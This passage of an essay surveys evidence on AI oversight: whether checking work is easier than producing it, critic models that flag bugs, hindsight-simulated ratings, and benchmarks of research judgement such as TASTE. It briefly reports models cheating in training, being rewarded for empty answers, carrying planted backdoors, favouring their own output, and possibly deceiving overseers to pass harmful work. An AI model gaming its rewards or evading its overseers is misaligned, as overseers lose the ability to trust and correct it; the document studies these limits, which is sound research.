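Leike also lists exceptions, where doing a task is easier than judging the result. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one.

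### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that verification is not easier in general. Checking is often easier than solving for problems in NP, but NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so this proves little about problems in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts (finishes instead of running for ever), but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

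The counterexample compares writing one convenient program with checking any program, but an overseer doesn't have to check every possible program. The overseer can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt, or require a proof that it does, and a cooperative writer can easily comply. The objection is stronger when the writer is uncooperative and will look for a program that seems fine but isn't.

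Leike concedes that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. Go programs that beat every human player lose to simple tricks. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would approve the training code.

Research can mislead a reviewer without anyone intending it to. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic pointed out that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. The empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B rewarded during training are a crude example of this.

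Much of the dispute comes from treating "easier" as if it meant "easy". In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a researcher more optimistic about verification. Wentworth writes that if checking solutions is generally easy, then delegation is fundamentally workable. But checking a solution can be easier than producing one and still be hard. For example, a refrigerator may have faults that its owner never notices, even though the owner could not have built a better one.

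How reliable an overseer must be depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Catching a third of a model's attempts to cheat may be enough to discourage cheating during training if the penalty is large, but it is not enough for approving plans when a single bad one would be a disaster.

The answers a verifier accepts are also less likely to be right when the task is harder. The verifier in the earlier worked example raised accuracy from 40% to 64%. If the model were right only 1% of the time, just 2.6% of the answers the same verifier accepted would be right. To get back to 64%, it could accept only about one in every 220 wrong answers. This is a problem for the oversight argument, which is mostly about hard tasks.

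### Who knows more, the writer or the judge?

A writer who multiplies the primes 83 and 97 knows that 8,051 is a product of two primes. A judge who sees only 8,051 has to find the factors to check that claim. Here, writing is easier than checking because the writer has information that the judge lacks. If the writer also gives the factors, the judge can check the claim quickly.

An AI's overseer can easily be in the same position as that judge. A model that has worked on a program for hours has read files, tried alternatives and seen error messages that the reviewer never sees. Oversight therefore depends partly on making the model give the reviewer the information it used.

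Several of Leike's examples also involve added information, but in these the judge has it. Spectators have a scoreboard, and people shopping for a phone can read reviews by its users. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which buyers can't assess without laboratory equipment and which often lack the benefits sellers claim. The difference between the two markets is good evidence that information helps judges, but it does little to show that a judge with only the writer's information would do well.

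Leike leaves open whether overseers can rely on software being easier to judge than to write. Running a program gives the reviewer new information, but it is dangerous if the program may contain malicious code. He suggests that if the reviewer doesn't run the program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly check that it works properly. But trying out a website seldom reveals a security hole, so this check covers only some of what an overseer needs to know.

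### Critics that point out flaws

An overseer can also get help from a second model that looks for flaws. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a model that writes an entire codebase with many subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if another model points to a possible one, they can judge it much more easily than they could have found it. The criticism spares them the search, though it adds no information that the code didn't already determine.

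William Saunders and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI in 2022 with models that criticised summaries. According to Leike, people found 50% more flaws with the models' criticism than without it. He thought this was a surprisingly strong result, because the models weren't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He also suggested a possible explanation, that the people weren't very careful on their own. In that case, the gain may not carry over to work that careful people can't assess.

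Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models write good answers, tell good answers from bad, and state an answer's flaw in words. Leike discusses the difference between the last two abilities, called the discriminator-critique gap. Suppose a model trained to label answers detects 70 out of 100 flawed ones, but its written criticisms identify the flaw in only 55. In at least 15 cases, the model has some information about a flaw that its criticisms don't give the overseer.

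The measured gap was small, which Leike took as a sign that models are fairly good at explaining their own mistakes to people. It worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew. Later evidence on unspoken knowledge is mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained probes that found some in small models, while Sun and colleagues' probes found almost none.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

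Criticism is most useful when it names a fault, because someone can then check whether the fault is real. An overseer learns less when the critic finds nothing. Suppose half of all programs are flawed and a critic detects 70% of the flawed ones, with no false alarms. Of the programs it passes, 23% are flawed. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of a stronger model's wrong mathematics answers. At that detection rate, 45% of the passed programs would be flawed, compared with 50% before the check.

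### Giving the overseer an advantage

A judge may have an advantage if it gets more time than the writer had. Repeated checking helped Gemini 1.5 Pro choose among its own mathematics solutions, though it took a lot of computation. The checking could help because each problem contained everything needed to determine its answer. Even with more time, a judge can't learn what a user wanted but never stated, or how an untried experiment will turn out.

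Sources and tests can give an overseer some of the information that thinking alone can't. In the grading experiments described earlier, verified references and facts from a search made judges more accurate. Those results support giving overseers their own access to sources, since a model that chooses which documents the overseer sees can leave out the inconvenient ones.

Later outcomes are often the most informative evidence, but they arrive after the decision. Suppose a shopping assistant says a television has a feature it lacks. The customer may rate the conversation highly that evening and regret the purchase a week later. Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates a plausible outcome of the advice and the rater sees it before giving a rating. In shopping and other advisory tasks, models trained this way served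 users better than models trained on immediate ratings.

A simulated outcome provides no new information about the real world. It can still improve a rating, because the rater no longer has to predict the consequences right after reading the assistant's account of them. But if the simulator shares the assistant's mistake about the television, it will incorrectly show a satisfied customer.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) also uses hindsight as privileged information, in this case to train models to predict which research proposals a particular scientist prefers. The test covers seven scientists, with ten held-out pairs of proposals each, and a prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the preferred proposal in both orders. Guessing at random each time would succeed on a quarter of the pairs.

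Even a real outcome may be a poor measure of quality. *TastyBench* tested how well models could predict, from summaries, which of two papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, a fixed coding agent carries them out, and the model draws conclusions and designs the next ones. The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that a model can make good research decisions when it soon sees the results of each one. Because *TasteVal* only tests doing research, it doesn't show how well Opus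 5.5 would judge someone else's.

### Judging research proposals without a check

Research proposals are harder to judge because the experiments haven't been run yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety research.

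Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them rated the three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

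To estimate how well people would do, they compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The filters used only the first researcher's scores, so they did not guarantee this agreement.

The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 came first and was the only one above the range that luck would explain for a single model, though only narrowly. Its score could still be luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all of them had guessed on all 92 pairs, there would have been a roughly even chance of at least one scoring 60%. There is some evidence against luck: Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved similarly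 when it scored one proposal at a time.

Some of the failures seem to come more from applying the wrong standard than from being unable to recognise quality. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Fable 5's overall score implies that it got only about 4 of them right, far fewer than expected from guessing. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better in these pairs, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

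The models also had more familiar weaknesses. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Examples of researchers' past preferences helped only some models, and the models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a given researcher liked.

The researchers' disagreements show that reading a proposal is often not enough to judge it. Before discussion, they agreed with one another 53% of the time. Based on the transcripts, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal and 9% from someone not knowing earlier work, which more time or a search could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, which running the experiments could settle. A further 21% came from different views of what matters in a proposal, which an experiment probably couldn't settle.

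Researchers also had only 90 minutes for their first ratings of 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Because the labels are the researchers' preferences, a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right about which project would succeed.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, luck could plausibly explain any score between roughly 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. Still, being good at carrying out tasks evidently doesn't make a model equally good at predicting these preferences.

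Tests on office work raise a further doubt about using models as overseers. The research group Epoch AI grades models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models averaged 65%. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Models also preferred their own output to better human work. An overseer with that bias would approve work that a human expert would send back, and letting it choose among more drafts might not help.

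### What the evidence supports

The case for relying on a judge is stronger the more its verdict depends on an independent check rather than on the judge's own opinion.

| Use in oversight | What helps the overseer | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting formal proofs | A proof checker | Strong, if the formal statement says what people meant |
| Accepting programs | Tests that the writer has not seen | Good for ordinary mistakes, weak for hidden security flaws |
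| Grading final answers | A verified reference | Strong, but faulty reasoning can pass |
| Looking for faults in long work | A critic that names specific faults | Good for finding faults, weak for showing that none remain |
| Filtering answers with no new information | More computation | Small to moderate gains, mostly in mathematics and puzzles |
| Choosing research directions | Time and experience | Weak for models, moderate for people |

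None of these experiments tests a capable model that is trying to get harmful work past its overseer. The mistakes in them are mostly unintentional or were inserted by researchers. A critic's success at finding them is therefore only an upper estimate of how well it would do against a deliberate attack. Until there is better evidence, another model's unexplained approval is a poor reason to run untrusted code.

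Some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out. AI agents have already made progress where a number can measure success. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, they worked on ten measurable failures, and the company describes the results as early positive signals. It also warns that its tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. For now, people have to decide whether the proxies are good enough, which is a judgement much like the ones in TASTE.
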